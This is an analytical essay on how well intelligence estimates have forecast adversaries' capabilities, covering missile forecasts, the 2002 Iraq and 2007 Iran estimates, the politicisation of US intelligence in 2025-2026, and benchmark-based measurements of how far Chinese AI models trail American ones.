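The commission's five-year forecast can't be judged without knowing when North Korea decided to build a long-range missile. If it had already decided by July 1998, as the commissioners implied, the forecast was about fourteen years too early, but if it decided in about 2012, the forecast was almost exactly right. A forecast that can be defended by choosing a later start date is of limited use to someone deciding when to have a defense ready. The commissioners did better on warning, since the launch that August showed that the agencies could miss an important part of a missile until it flew.

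By its own measure, the 1999 estimate was about two years early on North Korea. A more lenient standard might count the forecast as correct, because North Korea put a satellite into orbit with a large three-stage rocket in December 2012, and the agencies had said that such rockets could be converted into ICBMs. The agencies were wrong about Iran, which had not tested an ICBM by 2015. Their analysts had split three ways on that question, and the most accurate group had put the chance of a test by then at less than even. The statements about what Iran could do are almost impossible to score, because a country may be able to test a missile and not do so.

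Diplomacy also makes the forecasts harder to score. In September 1999, within weeks of the estimate's release, North Korea pledged to stop testing long-range missiles and the United States announced that it would ease sanctions. The agencies had expected a Taepo Dong 2 test that year "unless delayed for political reasons". An alarming forecast can also look wrong because it prompted a government to prevent the predicted event.

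In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reported that before that year's American military campaign against Iran, the country had space rockets from which its engineers could produce a "military-viable" ICBM by 2035 if its leaders chose to. The commission's five-year estimate was for the first demonstration of a missile, while the 2026 estimate is for a militarily useful one, so the later date does not necessarily mean that Iran was further from an ICBM in 2026 than in 1998. Both estimates also depend on Iran's leaders deciding to build an ICBM, and neither group gave a probability for that decision.

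## Iraq's weapons in 2002 and Iran's nuclear programme since 2007

The Rumsfeld Commission had urged analysts to infer a country's plans from what it was buying, before any weapon appeared. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies applied this approach to Iraq, and most of them wrongly concluded from its purchases of high-strength aluminum tubes that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons program. The agencies then adopted stricter rules, and in 2007 they judged that Iran had stopped work on a nuclear weapon four years earlier. That judgment has held up fairly well, but many readers immediately misunderstood it. In 2025 President Trump publicly rejected the agencies' view of Iran, and the CIA stopped helping to write many of their joint assessments.

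The Iraq estimate was wrong about almost everything. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991, no stocks of biological weapons, and no substantial stocks of chemical ones. President Bush appointed a commission to investigate, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. In its *Case Study* (2005) of Iraq, the commission credited the agencies with little beyond their judgment that Iraqi missiles could fly farther than the United Nations allowed.

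### Three weeks to write

In September 2002 the Bush administration was making its case for war, but US intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) devoted to Iraq's weapons. The White House hadn't requested one, but four Democratic senators did, and the agencies finished it in three weeks, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 review. An Energy Department analyst told the committee that the process normally takes four to six months. Congress authorized the use of force on October 11, less than two weeks after the estimate was due.

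Analysts told the committee what they would have changed with more time. Two from the CIA wanted a phrase such as "we assess" before the statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Another regretted writing without any caveat that Iraq was vigorously pursuing uranium from Africa. A State Department analyst had disagreed with the judgment that Iraq was developing a drone to deliver biological agents, but he said the process had moved too fast for him to join the Air Force's dissent. The recorded dissents therefore understated the doubts about the drone.

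Most of the analysts thought they would have reached the same basic conclusions with more time, and the committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws. Much of the text came from papers the agencies had already approved, so the drafters mostly repeated old errors. Haste did more damage to the wording of the key judgments, which are all that many officials read.

### What the agencies were confident about

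The agencies attached confidence levels to eight of the *Key Judgments* (2002). They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and that the agencies were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs". High confidence in the second judgment was strange, since part of the evidence for a hidden program was that analysts couldn't see it. Iraq had hidden a great deal before, but once analysts accepted this judgment, finding nothing no longer counted against their view.

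In 2002, US intelligence agencies had moderate confidence in a two-part judgment that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. Stuart Cohen, who was acting head of the National Intelligence Council when it issued the estimate, later defended it in a statement reprinted by ProCon, saying the agencies had moderate confidence that Iraq did not have nuclear weapons. The Silberman–Robb commission instead attached the "moderate confidence" label to the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its program and could have a weapon within the decade. The agencies should have rated the two parts separately, since only the first was true.

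The low-confidence judgments were the most relevant to whether the United States needed to act soon. They concerned when Saddam would use his weapons, whether he would attack the American homeland, and whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda if he became desperate.

The nuclear forecast was conditional, like the missile forecasts of the 1990s. If Iraq obtained enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb's core) from abroad, it could build a weapon within several months to a year. If it had to make the material itself, it probably could not build a weapon until 2007 to 2009. In a much less likely case, if Iraq quickly got suitable tubes and all the other equipment and expertise it needed, it might have enough material by 2005 to 2007. In 1997 the agencies' nuclear experts had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material, but they acknowledged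 that they did not know whether that period had begun.

By 2002 most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme in about December 1998, when UN inspectors left. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding the evidence inadequate and refusing to give a date for completing "activities it does not now see happening". This was the best answer that any agency offered, because Iraq had no programme to complete. But the bureau was not entirely right, since it thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep its nuclear options open.

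### The aluminum tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a rotor at high speed, and most agencies believed Iraq wanted the tubes for rotors. These agencies called Iraq's efforts to get the tubes, along with magnets and machine tools, "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment program. All agencies agreed that about 25,000 centrifuges based on tubes of that size could make enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year.

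Experts at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department accepted their technical judgment and concluded that Iraq most likely wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. It also cited evidence that Iraq was buying very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that didn't fit centrifuges, and was making unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. According to the Silberman–Robb commission, the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

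The other agencies had asked whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, when they should have asked which use was more likely. They dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story, so, as the commission complained, even evidence against their theory seemed to support it. General Keegan had reasoned similarly during the missile gap.

The Energy Department's experts rejected the most important piece of evidence, the aluminum tubes, but the department still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department doubted the main conclusion. An official who saw a near-unanimous judgment could not easily tell that the specialists best qualified to assess the tubes had rejected the majority's main reason for it.

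The agencies had also underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that it probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that its program had been much larger and much closer to success than they had thought. Analysts reasonably became more suspicious of Saddam, but the commission found that they gradually came to presume Iraq had the weapons and to demand proof that it did not. The earlier underestimate had made them too ready to believe alarming reports.

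### Curveball

Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single source, an Iraqi refugee in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his reports to the Americans, who had almost no direct access to him. The Silberman–Robb commission concluded that he had made up his story.

The commission faulted Defense Department officers for distributing Curveball's reports without vetting him properly, and CIA analysts for giving the reports too much weight because they fit what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged inside the agencies after the estimate came out, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove dubious claims from the speech he would give to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

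Powell's speech also included information from another source whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated that source's report but did not make sure analysts stopped relying on it. The commission also criticized the president's daily intelligence briefing, because a series of short articles on one subject can look like accumulating evidence even when they all depend on the same person.

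### What the public version left out

On October 4, 2002, the CIA released a public paper based on the estimate, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Readers could not compare it with the original until the White House declassified excerpts in July 2003, after the invasion. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words in those excerpts that the CIA had left out. Several changes stand out:

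| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Gaps in the evidence | agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects | no such statement |
| Chemical stockpile | probably 100 to 500 tons, with "little specific information" | probably a few hundred tons |
| Nuclear program | State Department's dissent set out at length | "most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding it |
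| Aluminum tubes | Energy and State disagreed with the majority | "some" specialists disagreed |
| Drone | Air Force disagreed that its main purpose was biological attack | "most analysts" believed that it was |
| Biological attack | possible by bombs, missiles, sprayers or covert operatives | the same, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |

Hasty editing could explain any one of these changes, but it should sometimes have made Iraq look less dangerous, and none of these changes did. White House officials had asked for a public paper months before the senators requested the estimate, and the CIA combined the two projects. Paul Pillar, then the National Intelligence Council's officer for the Middle East, helped write the public paper. He later told the PBS program *Frontline* that he regretted it because its purpose had been to strengthen the case for war.

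### Did politics cause the error?

Neither the Senate committee nor the Silberman–Robb commission found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgments about Iraq's weapons. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) recounts that the committee did find most of the estimate's major judgments overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. The Heritage Foundation took the committee's report to mean that politics had not shaped the analysis. The analysts who spoke to the commission all said that pressure had never led them to alter a judgment, and the commission blamed thin evidence and poor analysis for the errors.

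The commission, however, had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and the Senate committee postponed that question until 2008. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee then concluded that the intelligence available at the time did not support several specific claims by the administration about Iraq's weapons.

In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review likewise found no deliberate distortion. But it concluded that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had pushed judgments to the "outer limits" of the intelligence and left out warnings about how thin it was. The dossier said that Iraqi forces could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that the original report probably referred to battlefield munitions. Butler recommended that the next chair of the Joint Intelligence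 Committee be someone "demonstrably beyond influence".

The reviews also disagreed about African uranium. Butler thought the British claim that Iraq had sought it was well founded, partly because Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999. The American estimate included the State Department's view that such claims were "highly dubious", but put it on page 84, in an annex about the tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee concluded that the estimate had overstated what the agencies knew, and faulted the CIA for taking so long to examine documents about a supposed deal with Niger. In March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency revealed that the documents were forgeries.

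Pillar thought the American reviews had looked for politicization in the wrong way. He argued that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would detect only the crudest cases. He also thought the estimate had little to do with the decision to invade, because the administration had already decided and used the intelligence to justify its choice.

The political scientist Robert Jervis was more skeptical that politics had caused the error. He noted that countries opposed to the war, including France and Germany, also believed Iraq had illegal weapons. Officials had pressed hardest for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the CIA mostly resisted that pressure. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. In his view, it was reasonable to doubt that Saddam had given up his weapons when he was obstructing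 the inspectors who could have confirmed it.

Rovner, by contrast, considers Iraq a case of politicization, in which estimates lost their caveats as the American and British governments sought public support. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, calls the episode cherry-picking in *What They Want to Hear* and describes how a Pentagon office sent raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels while the dissents stayed classified.

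Jervis and Rovner seem to be explaining different parts of the mistake. Politics probably didn't cause the belief that Iraq had weapons, because the agencies had suspected Iraq for years and foreign services shared the suspicion. Politics better explains why officials presented that belief to the public with such certainty. The analysts blamed the deadline for the missing caveats, which doesn't settle whether politics also affected the classified estimate.

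### The reforms and the 2007 Iran estimate

In 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform law that created a Director of National Intelligence, separate from the head of the CIA. The law also called for standards of objective analysis and an official to whom analysts could report bias. The standards required analysts to describe their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. According to Curlee, they also protect recorded dissent and competitive analysis.

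The process of writing estimates also changed. The heads of the main collection agencies now had to submit formal assessments of how credible their sources were. Each estimate also included an explanation of what its probability words and confidence levels meant.

The first prominent test was *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, an NIE whose key judgments the government released on December 3, 2007. In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The new estimate was well advanced by mid-2007, but that summer the agencies received new intelligence about a halt in Iran's weapons work and reworked the text. Officials told reporters that counterintelligence specialists had checked whether Iran had planted the information. The specialists thought this was possible but unlikely.

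The released text began with the agencies' high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. The agencies also had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and they did not know whether it intended to build a weapon. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program.

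The dates were for when Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. The agencies thought late 2009 was the earliest possible date but very unlikely, and that Iran would probably have the capability sometime between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought it unlikely before 2013 because of foreseeable technical and management problems. All the agencies acknowledged that it might not happen until after 2015.

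The 2007 estimate on Iran was better than the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The agencies gave separate confidence levels to the halt in Iran's weapons programme, its duration and its completeness, whereas in 2002 they had given a single confidence level to a sentence that made two claims. They also distinguished Iran's ability to make the uranium for a bomb from its wish to build one.

### A definition in a footnote

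A footnote to the first judgment defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared civilian enrichment, which Iran had resumed in January 2006 and was expanding at its plant in Natanz.

Making the fissile material is usually the slowest and hardest part of building a first bomb. Iran could therefore halt its "program" as the footnote defined it while still making progress on the step that would determine when it could have a bomb. Readers who stopped at the first sentence learned that the program had halted but missed the later judgment that enrichment was continuing.

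Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a great victory. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger objected that the opening judgment gave a misleading impression of Iran's effort. Some conservatives accused officials who had come from the State Department of writing the estimate to block a war, but Vice President Cheney, a hawk on Iran, said he had no reason to question it. President Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. The estimate also complicated his campaign for sanctions, although the Security Council approved a third round three months later.

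In February 2008 Michael McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that he would have worded the judgments differently. He said the halted design work was probably the least significant part of the program. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, explained that the drafters had written for officials who already knew that Iran was enriching uranium. Late in the process, the administration decided to publish the judgments because they contradicted what the agencies had said publicly in 2005. The drafters could have told readers that enrichment was continuing by adding one clause to the first sentence.

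The judgment about the halt looks largely correct. In 2015 the UN's nuclear agency found that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to developing a bomb until the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009. Documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 also showed a large programme ending in 2003, though they suggested Iran had planned to continue parts of it in secret. The later activities and the secret plans support the Energy Department's doubts about whether the whole programme had stopped.

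The dates are harder to assess because Iran never made a weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium in that period. By 2014 American officials thought it could do so in about two months if it tried, which fits both the 2010–2015 window and the State Department's later date. An AGI estimate could similarly be misread if it opened by stating that a rival had "no AGI program" and excluded the rival's commercial laboratories in a footnote.

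### The president rejects the Iran judgment

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003, but the country's stock of enriched uranium was the largest ever held by a state without nuclear weapons. In June, when reporters reminded President Trump of her testimony, he said, "I don't care what she said," and that he thought Iran had been very close to a bomb. A few days later he told reporters she was wrong.

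Gabbard accused the media of taking her testimony out of context, and wrote that Iran could have a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. This doesn't contradict her testimony, which was about Iran's decisions rather than what it could do. But the new statement supported the president's position, which her testimony had counted against. An official estimating the likelihood of an Iranian bomb that year would have needed both.

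On June 22 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they had obliterated Iran's enrichment facilities. An early, low-confidence Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which soon leaked, suggested that the strikes had set the program back by only a few months. The White House called the assessment flatly wrong, and CIA director John Ratcliffe said newer intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. The agency had written its assessment within days of the attack, so a revision would not be surprising. But in August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence, while Curlee attributes the firing to the damage assessment.

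In 2026, when the United States fought a larger war with Iran, lawmakers asked Gabbard whether intelligence had shown an imminent threat. She answered that only the president could determine this, according to *When Intelligence Bows to Power* by The Steady State, a group opposed to the administration's handling of intelligence. Her answer is partly right, because the president decides how much risk is tolerable, but the agencies can estimate how soon an attack might come and how likely it is. Without such an estimate, Congress had little to compare with the president's claim.

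### Firings, retractions and a survey

The assessment that led Gabbard to fire the National Intelligence Council's top managers began in early 2025, when Curlee, then on the White House national security staff, relayed the question of whether the Venezuelan government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The answer would affect whether Trump could use an eighteenth-century law to deport suspected members. The council concluded that the government was not directing the gang. Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, then pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, but the acting chair refused.

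Curlee, who told reporters of being fired from Trump's National Security Council for being transgender, is not a neutral witness. But it is public record that the administration revoked the clearances of dozens of current and former officials, and that the CIA retracted or revised 19 older reports in 2026.

The administration presents its actions as a cure for politicization. According to RUSI's *The War on American Intelligence*, Gabbard, Ratcliffe and others said they were ridding the agencies of abuses committed under Democrats. They have some evidence. Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found a compressed schedule, excessive limits on who could see the evidence, and the inclusion of an unreliable dossier over the objections of senior analysts. Curlee accepts that these were real problems. But the review did not reject the finding that Russia had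 interfered, and the bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier endorsed the assessment.

The CIA said it withdrew the 19 reports to remove bias, after an outside advisory board had examined hundreds of its papers. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, O'Neill examined the three that the CIA published in redacted form. Their subjects included gender roles in extremism and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. He found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advocacy, and argued that a politically sensitive subject is not evidence of bias. Three of 19 is a small sample, but the CIA chose which reports to publish and could have picked the clearest examples of bias.

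In July 2026 the administration also released raw reports on China. Trump used them to allege that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies had concluded that Beijing did not intend to try to change the result. According to Curlee, one CIA note in the release had no date, named office or description of its sources, and used none of the required language about likelihood, so a reader could not tell how reliable the information was.

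The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity runs an annual staff survey that directly measures whether analysts feel pressure, but outsiders know little about it. In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic that significantly more respondents were worried about political influence on analysis than before Trump returned to office. According to passages in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), Harris learned of the unpublished results from several people familiar with them. Some respondents described pressure to reach preferred conclusions. They also cited the revoked clearances and what Harris called the president's routine misrepresentation of intelligence, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026).

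The survey is voluntary, and Harris could not find out how many people answered. Worried analysts may be more likely to respond, though they may be less likely to if they are frightened. The increase is suggestive, especially if participation was steady from year to year, but it cannot show whether any particular judgment changed.

### Joint estimates without the CIA

Leadership turnover made matters worse. In 2025 Gabbard cut her office's staff by about 40 percent. She resigned in June 2026, citing her husband's illness. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that Bill Pulte removed roughly 50 people within about a week of taking over as acting director. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton by 51 votes to 47, and he took office in August. Palmer (2026) reported in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that Clayton has reversed several of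 his predecessors' projects and wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies.

The conflict between Gabbard's office and the CIA did more direct damage to joint estimates. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported for Reuters on November 3 that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025. The council had relied heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia, and it also lost some of its own staff. Officials told them that the council was producing assessments more slowly and had written none focused on the war in Iran. Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the June 2025 strikes, and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of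 leaking.

The agencies dispute parts of this account. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work and the president's daily briefing. An official in the director's office said the number of assessments was close to the historical trend. In another version of the story, Banco and Landay cite one official who said the CIA had started co-writing some assessments again in recent months. Clayton has also resumed briefing Congress on election threats. The situation seems to have improved since the summer, though nobody has published figures that would settle the matter.

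Joint assessments are valuable partly because they put disagreements in one place. In 2002 anyone who read the full key judgments could see that the State Department disputed the case against Iraq. If agencies write separately, officials may see only the paper they like. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, warned that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to".

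Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House. House Democrats plan to investigate this when they take control in January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee, cites a separate survey in which intelligence staff reported real political pressure in 2025. If his investigators only ask analysts whether anyone forced them to change a judgment, they will repeat the method that Pillar criticized after Iraq. They could learn more by comparing drafts with final texts and listing assessments that analysts proposed but never wrote.

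## How far behind the United States is Chinese AI?

In 2026 most published measurements put the best Chinese AI models two to ten months behind the best American ones, counting only models that the public can use. Researchers can measure this gap far more directly than analysts in the 1950s could count Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies release most of their leading models as open weights, files that anyone can download and test. It is much harder to find out whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI, and test scores are little help.

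### Counting the lag in months

The usual method is to find how long ago an American model first matched a Chinese model's test score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. No open-weight model had scored higher by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

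The same model was therefore two or three months behind, depending on the day. The lag is always smallest on the day a model is released, because it grows by a day every day until the next release. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore calculates the lag for every day and averages the results. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since the United States last had no better model. The average from 2023 to the end of 2025 was seven months. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

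People still quote the seven-month average, but it includes 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers were much further behind. For open-weight models, including American ones, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with its 2025 figure of three months.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are, because the same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag meant closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If task length doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks almost three times as long.

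Gaps in points can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a lead look smaller than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) puts the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, but a few points can take months to gain, especially on tests where every good model scores close to 100 percent.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

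The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model was about two months behind, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* reaches the same estimate using an independent index. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months.

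CAISI estimates the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability. It estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so DeepSeek's model would solve a task about 7 percent of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time.

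The models differed much more on some tests than on others. On a mathematics contest from 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but they can't easily tune it to questions they haven't seen. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. The larger gap on PortBench doesn't prove that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, though. The mathematics contest was too easy to separate the models, and PortBench may measure a kind of work at which DeepSeek is weaker.

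*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern across open models. It puts them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models. These tests covered only hacking,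 so Kimi K3 may have been closer to the best American models in other areas.

Hacking is also where American officials worry most. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, argues that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. It cites an American developer's finding in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is only slightly less than six, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a slightly longer lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The bigger change is that a model half a year behind the frontier can now do serious damage.

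The main measurements compare as follows:

| Model | Lag | Measured by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI | includes the early years |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka | release-day figure |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months | DeepSeek | developer chose the tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI | few private tests |
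| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months, 4 on hacking | CAISI | released models only |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka | release-day figure |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry | hacking only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka | release-day figure |

The lags estimated by Raschka and CAISI both shrank during 2026, so the gap probably narrowed. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is three to seven months. The lower figure is Raschka's for December 3, and the upper one adds about four months because lags have been that much longer on private tests than on public ones.

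### Hidden models, copying and chips

None of these measurements covers models that companies have not released. If an American laboratory held a model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese one waited only a month, a public lag of three months would mean a real lag of six. How long companies on each side wait is a secret in Nye's sense.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes the gap harder to judge. The House report says that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to harvest outputs from American models, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. If so, Chinese companies could follow the leaders but would struggle to pass them, and the lag might widen if American companies blocked the copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain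 Kimi K3's weak hacking results.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that the copying is serious but can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories also publish genuine innovations. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* similarly credits Moonshot's progress to steady work on data, algorithms and training tools, and estimates that the model cut the lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

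The American lead is much larger in chips and data centers, which are a better guide to future models than to current ones. Chan reported that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

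China is increasing its own production of AI chips. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers were aiming for a fivefold increase in advanced chip output within one to two years. These are targets, and analysts who treat them as forecasts would repeat the mistake Americans made with Soviet factories. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing machines, so many of their chips come out defective. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. However, a count of chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, and it may also miss smuggled chips.

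### The DeepSeek shock

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the American lead in AI at two or three years. By Epoch's measure, the lead was already little more than one year. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and many Americans expected the restrictions to hold Chinese developers back.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model to the public with o1-preview 130 days earlier. DeepSeek released the weights for free. It had reported that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 from, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the whole cost.

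Investors feared that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought. On January 27 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

The spending plans for 2026 show that the investors' fear was wrong. R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could reproduce a new American method within months, but open models then fell further behind. By Epoch's measure, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by the end of that year. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models, in 2025, it found them behind American ones in performance, security and even cost. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* adds that R1 never saw much economic use.

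Interconnects attributes R1's success to DeepSeek's unusual speed in switching to reasoning models. Kimi K3 is better evidence that Chinese companies are catching up, because Moonshot built it by improving every part of a known method, which other companies can also do. Yet R1 caused more alarm, mainly because people had not expected it.

### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Two months before R1's release, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its 2024 report, which defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and proposed multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered no evidence that China was racing to AGI. The objection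 is serious because the case for a crash program depended on what China's leaders had decided, while good Chinese models show only what Chinese companies can do.

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Their national plans focus on putting AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Robots are a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan. Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its purpose is to make the country largely self-sufficient in semiconductors.

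Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation makes the Party sound much more interested in AGI than the second.

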